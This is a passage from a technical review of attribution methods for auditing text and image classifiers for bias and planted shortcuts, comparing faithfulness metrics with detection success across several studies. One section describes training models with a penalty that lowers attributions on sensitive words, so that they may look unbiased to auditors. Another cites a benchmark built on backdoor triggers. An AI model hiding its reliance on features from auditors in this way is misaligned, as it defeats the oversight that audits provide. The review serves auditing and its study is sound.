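| BERT | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.56 | 0.20 |

"No clear link" is a fair summary of three of these correlations, but the fourth, 0.56, is moderate and positive. It would be statistically significant on its own (p is about 0.03), though not after correcting for its being the largest of four.

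The 0.56 also has limited practical value. The eight least comprehensive methods on Qwen3-4B all have fairness correlations of 0.17 or lower, while six of the seven most comprehensive reach at least 0.25. Comprehensiveness therefore separated mostly poor methods from mostly good ones. But among the top seven, the rank correlation is −0.43, so comprehensiveness did not help identify the best method. This suggests that faithfulness may be useful for ruling out poor methods but not for ranking the rest, although seven methods are too few to be confident about that.

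An auditor who chose the method with the highest comprehensiveness would have done better than average on Qwen3-4B but not on BERT. On BERT, that method was DecompX, which scored 0.40. The average across all 15 methods was 0.43 and the best score was 0.66, so choosing at random would have worked about as well. On Qwen3-4B, it was unsigned occlusion, which scored 0.26, compared with an average of 0.15 and a best score of 0.32.

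All these correlations are uncertain because they are based on only 15 methods. The correlation of −0.04 on BERT has a conventional 95% interval of about −0.54 to 0.48, and the correlation of 0.56 on Qwen3-4B has one of about 0.07 to 0.84. BERT's results therefore don't rule out a moderate relation in either direction. These intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the methods as independent. On Qwen3-4B, the four L2 versions have almost the same comprehensiveness (12.30 to 12.44) and similar fairness correlations (0.25 to 0.32). Counting them as one method lowers the correlation on Qwen3-4B from 0.56 to 0.47.

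### What happens when the sign is dropped

The two versions of occlusion differ only in whether they keep the sign of the scores. On BERT, dropping the sign lowered comprehensiveness from 13.16 to 0.79 but raised the fairness correlation from 0.62 to 0.66.

Comprehensiveness suffers because it rewards only a fall in the predicted class's score. Suppose a classifier gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.70, and the words contribute independently. An insult adds 0.20, the word "Muslim" adds 0.10 and the word "friendly" takes away 0.25. Signed occlusion ranks the insult first, "Muslim" second and "friendly" last. Unsigned occlusion puts "friendly" first and the insult second:

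| Words removed | Score after following the signed ranking | Fall | Score after following the unsigned ranking | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| Top two | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

The toxicity score falls by an average of 0.25 with the signed ranking and rises by an average of 0.15 with the unsigned one. The unsigned ranking correctly identifies the words with the largest effects, but its top-ranked word lowers the toxicity score, so removing that word raises the score.

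Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found the same effect in models trained to handle masked text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches in which half of the texts had a random share of their words masked, anywhere from none to all. They then masked the top-ranked words step by step and measured how much faster the model's performance fell than when they masked random words. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, signed occlusion scored 51.6 and unsigned occlusion 16.6, while signed Integrated Gradients scored 31.8 and the unsigned version 13.7. The lower scores of unsigned methods are therefore not just a side effect of testing models on masked text they weren't trained to handle.

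Madsen and colleagues explain that a signed method can selectively remove the words that support the model's current answer, which pushes the model towards the opposite answer. They doubt that comparing signed and unsigned methods is fair. A sign also helps only if it is correct. On SST2, input times gradient scored −3.7 with signs, which is worse than masking random words, and 7.1 without them.

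The sign of a reliance score can make unfairness harder to detect, because individual unfairness counts a change of 0.20 the same whether the swap raises or lowers the probability. In the table of four comments about black people, the comment about the church is the most unfair but has the lowest signed reliance, while the second most unfair comment has the highest. Without the signs, these two comments have the highest reliance, and the correlation between reliance and unfairness rises from −0.46 to 0.996.

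In the actual experiment, the gain on BERT was far smaller, at 0.04, and the fairness correlation on Qwen3-4B fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.26. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues calculate the correlation separately for each group and predicted class. If "black" nearly always pushes the model towards "toxic", its scores mostly have the same sign within each of these sets, so dropping the sign makes little difference.

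The larger differences are between the mean and L2 versions of a method. On BERT, the gradient's fairness correlation is 0.06 with the mean and 0.50 with the L2 norm. Wang and colleagues attribute the mean versions' weaker results to having to get the direction of each word's effect right. That may be part of the reason, but the mean also loses information when positive and negative coordinates cancel. Occlusion is the only method tested with and without its sign while nothing else changed, and the sign made little difference. Testing the absolute value of the mean scores would help separate the two explanations. If the mean versions still did badly, cancellation would be the main problem.

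Wang and colleagues support their conclusion by noting that mean versions can be more faithful than L2 versions but worse at detecting bias. The L2 version detects bias better in all eight comparisons (four methods on two models). By either faithfulness metric, the mean version is more faithful in three of them (Integrated Gradients on both models and input times gradient on BERT). In the other five, the L2 version is both more faithful and better at detecting bias.

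Mixing signed and unsigned methods also accounts for much of the missing correlation on BERT. The rank correlation between comprehensiveness and bias detection is 0.88 among the seven signed methods and −0.43 among the eight unsigned ones. On Qwen3-4B, the pattern reverses, with 0.05 for the signed methods and 0.67 for the unsigned ones. With so few methods in each group, neither pattern is a safe basis for a rule that auditors can rely on faithfulness when comparing methods of only one type.

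Unsigned occlusion also behaves differently on Qwen3-4B. Dropping the sign made sufficiency much worse, from 13.73 to 20.36, as expected if the top-ranked words now include some that oppose the verdict. But comprehensiveness rose from 20.05 to 22.48. This couldn't happen if each word had a fixed effect, because removing the words with the largest positive effects would then always lower the model's confidence the most. Some words that raise confidence when removed alone must lower it when removed together with others. Occlusion can't detect this because it tests one word at a time.

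### Why the most faithful methods were not the best detectors

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the two differences already discussed, between judging all the words and only the sensitive ones, and between masking and swapping. The occlusion results give some idea of how much the second difference matters. An occlusion score is the effect of masking a word, so it measures that effect without error. Its fairness correlation therefore indicates how closely the effect of masking a group word follows the effect of swapping it. On BERT, unsigned occlusion reaches 0.66, the highest value of any method, so masking is a fairly good substitute for swapping there. DecompX reaches only 0.40, even though it is more comprehensive. The difference between masking and swapping can't explain that shortfall, since it affects occlusion too. DecompX may be accurate about most of the words but less accurate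 about the sensitive ones, or the signs of its scores may lower its correlation more.

On Qwen3-4B, occlusion scores only 0.27, so the effect of masking a group word poorly predicts the effect of swapping it for another. The L2 versions of three gradient-based methods score slightly higher (0.31 or 0.32), perhaps because they don't depend on how the model's output changes when a word is masked. Even a method that perfectly described the effects of masking would be of limited use for finding unfairness in this model.

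Another possible cause of the gap is that comprehensiveness and sufficiency ignore how large the attributions are. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) mask a random part of each word's vector, in proportion to the word's attribution, instead of removing or keeping the whole word. In their experiments, these softer metrics gave higher scores to the more faithful explanations more consistently than the standard metrics did. They might also predict bias detection better, because they account for the size of the attributions. This would be fairly easy to test on Wang and colleagues' classifiers, since it needs only a new faithfulness score for each method.

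### Models trained to hide the evidence

A developer can use attributions to reduce bias as well as to find it. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers with an extra penalty on the attribution of sensitive tokens:

L = L_task + α × L_debias

L_task is the usual training loss, L_debias is the average attribution on the sensitive tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training with this penalty reduced several kinds of unfairness with little drop in accuracy. But such a model may only look unbiased, because the developer has trained it to produce low attribution scores on the words an auditor checks.

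Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test on BERT models debiased for race in this way. Occlusion and the L2 versions of the gradient, input times gradient and DeepLIFT still detected unfair predictions about as well as before, and sometimes better. Attention became much worse at detecting them, especially when the penalty had used attention. Integrated Gradients also got worse when the penalty used gradients. An auditor who knew only the results on ordinary BERT, where attention tied with occlusion at 0.62, might have chosen attention, which could then have missed unfair predictions in a model debiased with attention.

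Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that was more pessimistic about such training, and suggest that this is because it looked only at the size of the attributions, without comparing them with a measure of fairness. If the penalty shrank every score on "black" to a tenth of its former size, an auditor looking for large scores would find none, but one who ranked the comments by score would get the same order as before. The shrinkage would also make the model look fairer than other models in a comparison of average scores, and Wang and colleagues found attributions unreliable for choosing between models.

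They also tested models debiased in ordinary ways, such as by rebalancing the training data. The low fairness correlations were mainly in models with little unfairness left, such as those trained on comments with swapped identity words. A low correlation is less worrying in these models because there is less unfairness to find. It is also partly a statistical effect, because small errors in the scores can reorder the comments when nearly all of them have an unfairness close to zero.

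### Other tasks, models and word lists

To check whether the detection results depended on hate speech, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-4B on 1,000 tweets labelled for sentiment, half mentioning men and half mentioning women. Occlusion and the L2 versions could again reach high fairness correlations. Occlusion also did well at detecting race bias in two language models that had not been aligned to human values, one of which also had no instruction training.

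Wang and colleagues also tested an incomplete word list, because an auditor is unlikely to think of every word that marks a group. They computed reliance from only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her") but still measured unfairness with the full list of 222 words for each gender. Detection hardly got worse. This is encouraging for gender, but pronouns are common in any text about a man or a woman. Race and religion have no equally short list that covers so many comments, so leaving out words could worsen detection more for them.

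These checks concern which methods detect bias, but the comparison with faithfulness covers only race, one dataset and two models. The correlation, weak on BERT and moderate on Qwen3-4B, could be stronger or weaker for religion or on the Jigsaw comments.

### What the swap leaves out

The results also depend on defining usefulness by word swaps, an approach that Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, developed for toxicity classifiers. They describe a model that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their measure is the average size of the change over all the swaps:

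gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over the swapped versions x′

Individual unfairness takes the average before the absolute value, so opposite changes can cancel. Suppose a comment has a toxicity score of 0.5 with "Muslim", 0.2 with "Christian" and 0.8 with "Jewish". The gap is 0.3, since each swap changes the score by 0.3. But individual unfairness compares 0.5 with the average of 0.2 and 0.8, also 0.5, so it is zero. A method that correctly highlighted "Muslim" in that comment would lose credit for it. With only two groups, no changes can cancel and the two measures agree, so this does not affect the faithfulness results for race.

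A change in score after a swap isn't always unfair, either. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so a good classifier should score them differently. They expect such cases to be more common among toxic comments, so they focus on non-toxic ones. Wang and colleagues removed insulting references to groups, which removes the most obvious cases. But a comment can express a harmful stereotype without any insulting word, and swapping the group can turn a familiar slander into an odd remark. A method gets credit in the fairness correlation for finding these comments even when the classifier is right to score the two versions differently.

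Swaps can miss bias as well. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", in which more than the group word has to change. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) compared simple substitution with rewrites by a language model, using Perspective API, a public service that scores the toxicity of comments. Substituting the group word changed the score by an average of −0.04 for comments about Judaism, compared with −0.15 for comments about transgender people. The samples were very small, but the small change for religion may mean that the classifier treats every mention of a religion as similarly toxic, which a swap can't detect. If an attribution method then correctly gave the religious word a high score, the fairness correlation would count that score as a mistake.

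## Tests with planted shortcuts

When swapping a word in a comment changes a classifier's score, it can be unclear whether the classifier is biased or is right to score the two versions differently. Planted shortcuts avoid this problem. Researchers add a feature, such as an invented word or a hospital tag, to the training data and check that the model relies on it before they look at the attributions.

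These tests alone can't establish whether faithfulness predicts usefulness, because they count finding a planted token as evidence of both. But they can show why methods fail. Sometimes the attribution misrepresents the model, and a more faithful method would do better. Other times the attribution is accurate, but the auditor still misses the shortcut. The more common this second kind of failure is, the less the auditor gains from choosing the most faithful method.

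### Looking for a known shortcut

In 2021, Bastings and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on text. They planted shortcuts in single sentences from film reviews (the SST2 dataset), in full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The three shortcuts were a single invented token, a token that matters only when another is present, and a pair of tokens whose order matters. They trained BERT and an LSTM (an older type of network that processes text one word at a time) on each of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

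For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens by itself into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a strange token alone would not make the planted texts stand out. The models' accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the shortcut.

Averaged over the three datasets, the precision of the main methods (the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted) comes to:

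| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients, best baseline | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient reached a precision of 0.99 or more in seven of the nine combinations, and its lowest score was 0.87. The mean of the same gradient scored between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues use this difference to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean, found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

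On the LSTM, the L2 norm scored close to 0.5 on every two-token shortcut, which usually means that it found one token and missed the other. In the toxicity comments where one token counted only when another was present, an auditor would have had to read an average of 26 tokens down the ranking to find both, compared with only two for BERT. If she saw only the first token, she might test it by adding it to other comments, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on it.

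Input times gradient found every single-token shortcut on the LSTM but fewer than half on BERT. A developer who validated it on the LSTM would not have known that it would fail on BERT. Even on the LSTM, its precision fell to 0.35 for one of the two-token shortcuts in long reviews. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the gradient alone works better on BERT because BERT's residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

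The settings of a method can matter as much as the choice of method. For the single-token shortcut in long reviews, Integrated Gradients on BERT had a precision of 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. More computation did help LIME, whose precision on the ordered pair in long reviews rose from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000.

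Zhang and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in their hand-built image network. The images have a very dark grey background, and Integrated Gradients passes the faithfulness test when its baseline is exactly that grey but fails when the baseline is black, a common default. LIME passes or fails depending on which algorithm divides the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, identifies the right pixels but often gives them the wrong sign.

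These are all failures of faithfulness, because the models depended on features that the methods ranked too low. But a standard faithfulness metric would not necessarily have helped an auditor avoid them. On Wang and colleagues' BERT classifier, Integrated Gradients with mean pooling had more than twice the comprehensiveness of the L2 norm of the gradient. An auditor using that metric would have chosen Integrated Gradients, even though it found planted shortcuts less often than the L2 norm did. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it combines two studies with different classifiers and comprehensiveness favours signed methods.

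Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more realistic shortcut than invented tokens that always give away the label. They put actors' names into film reviews, with one actor appearing only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The classifier was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Putting names in 0.3% of the training reviews lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points on reviews where the name pointed to the wrong label. With names in 1% of the training reviews, the model got all such reviews wrong.

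Eshuijs and colleagues then took 1,000 positive reviews and tested each one with the "negative" actor's name and again with a random name. A good attribution method should give the planted name a higher score than the random one. This is a stricter test than precision alone, because a method that highlights every name would fail it. LIME separated the names better than Integrated Gradients. A new method, Head-based Token Attribution, did about as well as LIME by one measure and left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. The new method multiplies the attention a token receives by how strongly the information passed on from that token favours one label. It needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

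The comparison probably favors the new method, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same shortcuts. They warn that the method could mislead when a model processes the whole sentence properly. The model may gather its result at the final full stop, and the method would then give that full stop a high score.

Other recent tests vary how much the model relies on the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) plants a patch in a growing share of training images and then adds it to photographs of ships. As the patch becomes more common in training, a larger share of the most important pixels falls inside it, as it should. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a similar design for methods that score whole concepts instead of pixels. As a classifier comes to depend on the shortcut, its real concepts should get lower scores. But on a set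 of celebrity photographs, the scores from one established method jumped when every training image had the shortcut, even though the classifier's accuracy without it had collapsed. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, plant the kind of hidden trigger an attacker might use. They point out that the results of such tests also depend on how the evaluator post-processes the attributions and which output she explains.

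### Looking for an unknown shortcut

In all these tests, the researchers knew which feature to check. Adebayo and colleagues asked in 2022 whether explanations can also help someone who doesn't know this. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs (to identify the breed). They planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. In the bone-age data, for example, only X-rays of children before puberty had the tag.

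Adebayo and colleagues measured each model's reliance on a signal with a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the signal and that the model didn't assign to the class tied to it, added the signal, and calculated the fraction that the model then assigned to that class. If 180 of 200 X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when they get a tag, the score is 0.9. They counted a model as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

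They then compared heatmaps with a standard index of visual similarity. Two random images score close to 0, while values of 0.5 to 0.7 suggest moderate similarity and values above 0.75 high similarity.

| Measure | What it compares | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The reliant model's map of a tagged image and a map that marks only the tag | High |
| Cause for concern | The reliant and clean models' maps of an untagged image | Low |
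| False alarm | The reliant and clean models' maps of a tagged image | Low |

Guided backpropagation computes a modified gradient, discarding negative values as it works back through the network.

| Method | Known signal, tag | Known signal, blur | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
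| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was present, and none did well with the blur. Guided backpropagation was the best at marking a known tag but the worst on the other two measures of the tag. An auditor who chose it for its success with known shortcuts would have seen nearly the same maps of untagged images from the model that relied on the tag as from the clean model.

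Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal a shortcut when the auditor sees only images without it. The evidence is weaker for the other three methods, because a score of 0.35 to 0.39 means that the two models' maps looked quite different. But this difference doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut, since two clean models trained from different random weights might also produce different maps. An auditor also usually has only one model to look at.

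To see what people make of such explanations, they asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess dog-breed classifiers. The researchers told one group which spurious signals might be present and left the other group uninformed. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the study tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user names, and a method that shows the training images with the most influence on a prediction. A control condition offered predictions alone. The median ratings were:

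| Explanation | Clean model, uninformed | Clean model, informed | Reliant model, uninformed | Reliant model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants with TCAV rejected the reliant model. Heatmaps had some effect on uninformed participants, whose median rating of the reliant model was 3, compared with 4 without explanations. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company would be unlikely to withdraw a model because its reviewers were undecided.

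More surprisingly, informed participants did no better with heatmaps than uninformed ones, even though the heatmaps do highlight a visible tag. Perhaps they saw the highlight but could not judge how much the tag mattered, because heatmaps also highlight many other things. TCAV gives a separate score for the suspected signal, which is easier to act on. More faithful heatmaps would not necessarily have helped these participants.

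### Why an accurate map can miss the shortcut

Suppose two arthritis detectors judge the joint in the same way, but one also adds 0.5 to its score whenever the hospital tag is present. They give the same output for every image without the tag. Occlusion therefore produces identical maps on such an image, unless the covering patch happens to look like a tag. Both maps are completely accurate, and neither shows any sign of the tag. The gradients might differ, because they depend on how the score would respond to small changes in the pixels, but the auditor would at best see a faint mark on an empty corner.

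She therefore has to look at images that contain the tag, which is unlikely to happen if the tag is rare. If 1% of the images have it and she inspects 50 at random, she has a 40% chance of seeing at least one. She would need to inspect about 300 for a 95% chance. In the experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, names in 0.3% of the reviews did serious damage. Someone who read 50 random training reviews would have had a 14% chance of seeing one of those names.

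Reading this many maps takes specialists a long time, as *RoentMod* (2025) notes about X-rays. According to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), shortcuts are also hard to recognise from individual maps because they often change position between images, while summaries of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset can miss shortcuts that matter only occasionally. The paper instead divides images into segments and tabulates the average attribution of each segment.

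An auditor can improve her chances of finding a shortcut by starting with the model's mistakes. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) shows an X-ray in which a model wrongly detected a collapsed lung. Four explanation methods highlighted the chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Here the shortcut was a distinct object, someone inspected an image that contained it, and a specialist could see why a tube is not evidence that the lung is still collapsed.

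The blurred background does not meet the first of these conditions. A heatmap can show where the important pixels are but not which of their properties matters. If it highlights the background, the model may be using the background's colour, its texture, an object in it or the blur, and the heatmap looks the same in each case. Even perfect attributions have this limitation. It may not fully explain the low scores for blur, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks, because the methods may also have failed to highlight the background.

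The problem is worse when the shortcut lies inside the region a doctor would examine. *Mask of Truth*, which tests models on medical images with parts masked out, raises the concern that a model detecting glaucoma from photographs of the eye could focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature in it. A specialist who saw the map would be reassured, even though the map doesn't show that the model uses the signs of disease.

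### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than Adebayo and colleagues found. They first show that the similarity measures are hard to interpret, because ideal heatmaps and pure noise can get nearly the same scores. They drew ideal heatmaps for a shortcut in simple images of hearts and ovals. These scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, and noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and noise scored 0.996.

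Cardozo and colleagues instead test whether a computer can tell from a single explanation whether the model behind it relies on the shortcut. They train 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it. They then train a detector on explanations from 70 models of each type and test it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The idea comes from information theory, where a perfect detector's loss, in bits, would equal one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different the two groups of explanations are. They report accuracy instead because real detectors usually have a higher loss than this.

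Noise scored 0.51 on the new measure, and the ideal maps scored 0.82. The ideal maps did not reach 1 because they are the same for both kinds of model when the image lacks the shortcut and belongs to an unrelated class, as with the two arthritis detectors.

The real heatmaps, from Integrated Gradients, did much better than that on such images. The table gives results for two datasets of simple shapes, one flat (dSprites) and one three-dimensional (3dshapes):

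| Shortcut | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated class without shortcut | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated class without shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With 3dshapes, the detector could nearly always recognise a model that relied on the shortcut from one heatmap of an image unrelated to the shortcut, although people could see no obvious sign of the reliance in these heatmaps. The detector probably succeeded because models trained with a shortcut also differ in other ways, which the two arthritis detectors did not. For example, a model that can recognise one class by a small square may learn less about that class's shape, which could change how it processes every image.

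This shows that explanations can contain information about a shortcut, at least in simple images, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to use that information. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate detector for each shortcut on labelled explanations from 140 models, which requires already knowing what the shortcut is. The detector also gives only a yes or no answer and doesn't locate the problem. A more convincing test would be to train the detector on squares and stripes and then see whether it recognises models that rely on noise. Until a test like that succeeds, the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues still holds for people who read heatmaps.

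Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid reading maps by eye. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) trains a second classifier to predict a sensitive attribute from the same images and compares how the two models rank the image regions by importance. If the rankings agree, the first model may be using the attribute. This method still requires someone to suspect the attribute in advance.

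*UNMASK* (2026) screens text features for possible shortcuts using a classifier's predictions. For a feature associated with a particular label, it takes texts whose correct label is different and compares how often the classifier predicts the associated label with and without the feature. For example, if a classifier flags 30% of harmless comments that contain "mosque" and 8% of those that don't, the word becomes a candidate shortcut. The method then tests the candidates on altered versions of the texts. The screening doesn't use attributions, so its results don't depend on how faithful they are.

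### False alarms

An attribution method can also highlight a feature that the model doesn't rely on. Adebayo and colleagues checked for this by comparing the clean models' maps of tagged images with a map that marks only the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient's map resembled the tag-only map slightly more for the clean model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). The other three methods scored only a little higher for the reliant model. Highlighting the tag for a clean model is mostly a failure of faithfulness, since adding a tag rarely changed that model's answer. TCAV was less prone to this error.

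Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and added a faint watermark to some of the photographs. In one version of the training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In a second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in a third, none did. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) was 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

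Clark and colleagues computed attributions for the same test images with and without a watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, an older method called deconvolution, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. When the watermark was present, its pixels typically got about twice the average importance, however the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this relative importance, while whether it had been a useful clue or evenly spread in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in the networks trained on images without watermarks.

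In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to find a photographer's watermark that a horse classifier relied on, and this became a standard example of what heatmaps can do. Clark and colleagues suggest that the watermark may have stood out because it was visually conspicuous. The attributions in their own experiment looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all. An auditor who saw the watermark highlighted could therefore conclude very little about whether it was a shortcut.

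Some of these highlights may have been faithful. A network trained on images with watermarks on half of all animals may have to correct for them, just as an X-ray model may use an empty corner to correct for the scanner's brightness. Watermarks also slightly impaired the networks trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 on ordinary photographs to 0.87 when half of the images had a watermark. An accurate attribution should give the watermark some importance in both cases, although it isn't a shortcut in either. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, so they could not see whether the watermark consistently pushed the reliant networks towards "dog", which might have distinguished them from the others.

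Another of their experiments is harder to defend on these grounds. They reversed the coding of pixel values so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well. But with the gradient-based SHAP and one version of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area instead of raising it. This is probably because these methods effectively multiply by a pixel's value or its distance from the baseline, and the reversed coding gives bright pixels values near zero. The result depends more on the arbitrary choice of coding than on the network's use of the watermark. *RoentMod* cites related evidence that some heatmaps hardly change when researchers replace a network's weights with random ones.

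Attribution methods for text can also be biased. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas in random order, with random labels. The models had nothing to learn and performed at chance. An unbiased method should then rank each of the 20 positions first equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this with a distance that is 0 for an even spread and 1 for the greatest possible difference.

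On BERT, the plain gradient's attributions depended most on token position, with distances of 0.39 to 0.53 across three datasets, compared with 0.11 to 0.23 for Integrated Gradients. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient's distance ranged from 0.05 to 0.66 depending on the dataset, and on one dataset its attributions were strongly skewed toward the first token. Attributions also depended on which word or punctuation mark appeared, generally more on ModernBERT than on BERT, although ModernBERT's generally depended less on position.

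On the dataset where Kamp and colleagues checked sufficiency and comprehensiveness, comprehensiveness was about zero for every method and sufficiency was zero or close to it, so neither metric identified the gradient as the most skewed method. The scores are still useful because they show that removing tokens hardly changed the models' outputs, which means no token mattered much. An auditor would need to check the size of the effect as well as the ranking to see this, since a ranking always puts some token first.

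The preferences may also come partly from the models. A network trained on random labels may actually respond most to the first token. Kamp and colleagues attribute part of the bias to the methods because different methods showed different preferences on the same model. That is reasonable, but methods that measure different things can disagree without either being wrong. In most of the study's tests, the method that differed most from the others was also the most skewed. This doesn't make it safe to reject an outlier, since on BERT the L2 norm of the gradient found planted tokens better than every other method.

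Bastings and colleagues inserted their tokens at random positions, and the gradient still ranked them first almost every time. This suggests that when one token decides the output, its effect outweighs any preference for position. Real bias is often weaker, and if "Muslim" changes a toxicity score by only 0.03, its attribution may depend as much on its position in the comment as on how the classifier uses it. An auditor can check for this by putting a neutral word in the same place and comparing the attributions, much as Eshuijs and colleagues compared planted names with random ones.

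## What happens when people read the explanations

The argument for choosing the most faithful method holds only if an auditor can tell from an attribution whether the output depends on a feature the model should ignore. The fairness correlation doesn't test this, because a program looks up the sensitive token's score and never overlooks it. A human auditor has to interpret shaded words in a comment or a heatmap over a photograph.

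### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin and colleagues measured how much people learn about a classifier from heatmaps. Participants studied images with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new images. The new images had no heatmaps because a heatmap could give away the answer. If a method drew a tick on every image the classifier called "wolf" and a cross on every image it called "husky", people could predict the answers perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

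The Utility score compares these participants with others who studied the same images and answers but no heatmaps. After K training images:

Utility-K = (accuracy after training with explanations) / (accuracy after training without them)

Accuracy here means agreement with the classifier, whether or not the classifier is right. Someone who recognises a husky and says "husky" gets no credit if the classifier said "wolf". A Utility-K of 1 means the explanations did not help. Each of the three rounds had five training images and seven test images. The overall Utility is the area under the Utility-K curve, scaled so that 1 still means no help.

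The study recruited 1,150 people online. About 240 per dataset passed the checks, or roughly 30 for each of eight conditions: six attribution methods, no explanation, and a control heatmap that marks eye-catching areas without using the classifier. Each person was in only one condition.

The first dataset repeats the wolf and husky demonstration of Ribeiro and colleagues, in which the classifier goes by the background. The classifier was wrong about half of the images, so knowing the animals was no help in predicting it. The second dataset has leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third has photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard network often confuses. An asterisk marks a Utility score significantly better than no explanation:

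| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Over the three rounds, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted the wolf and husky classifier's outputs 82% of the time, compared with 62% for people without explanations. This is good evidence that heatmaps can help people learn a classifier's simple bias. The control heatmap didn't help, so the gain didn't come just from having something extra to look at.

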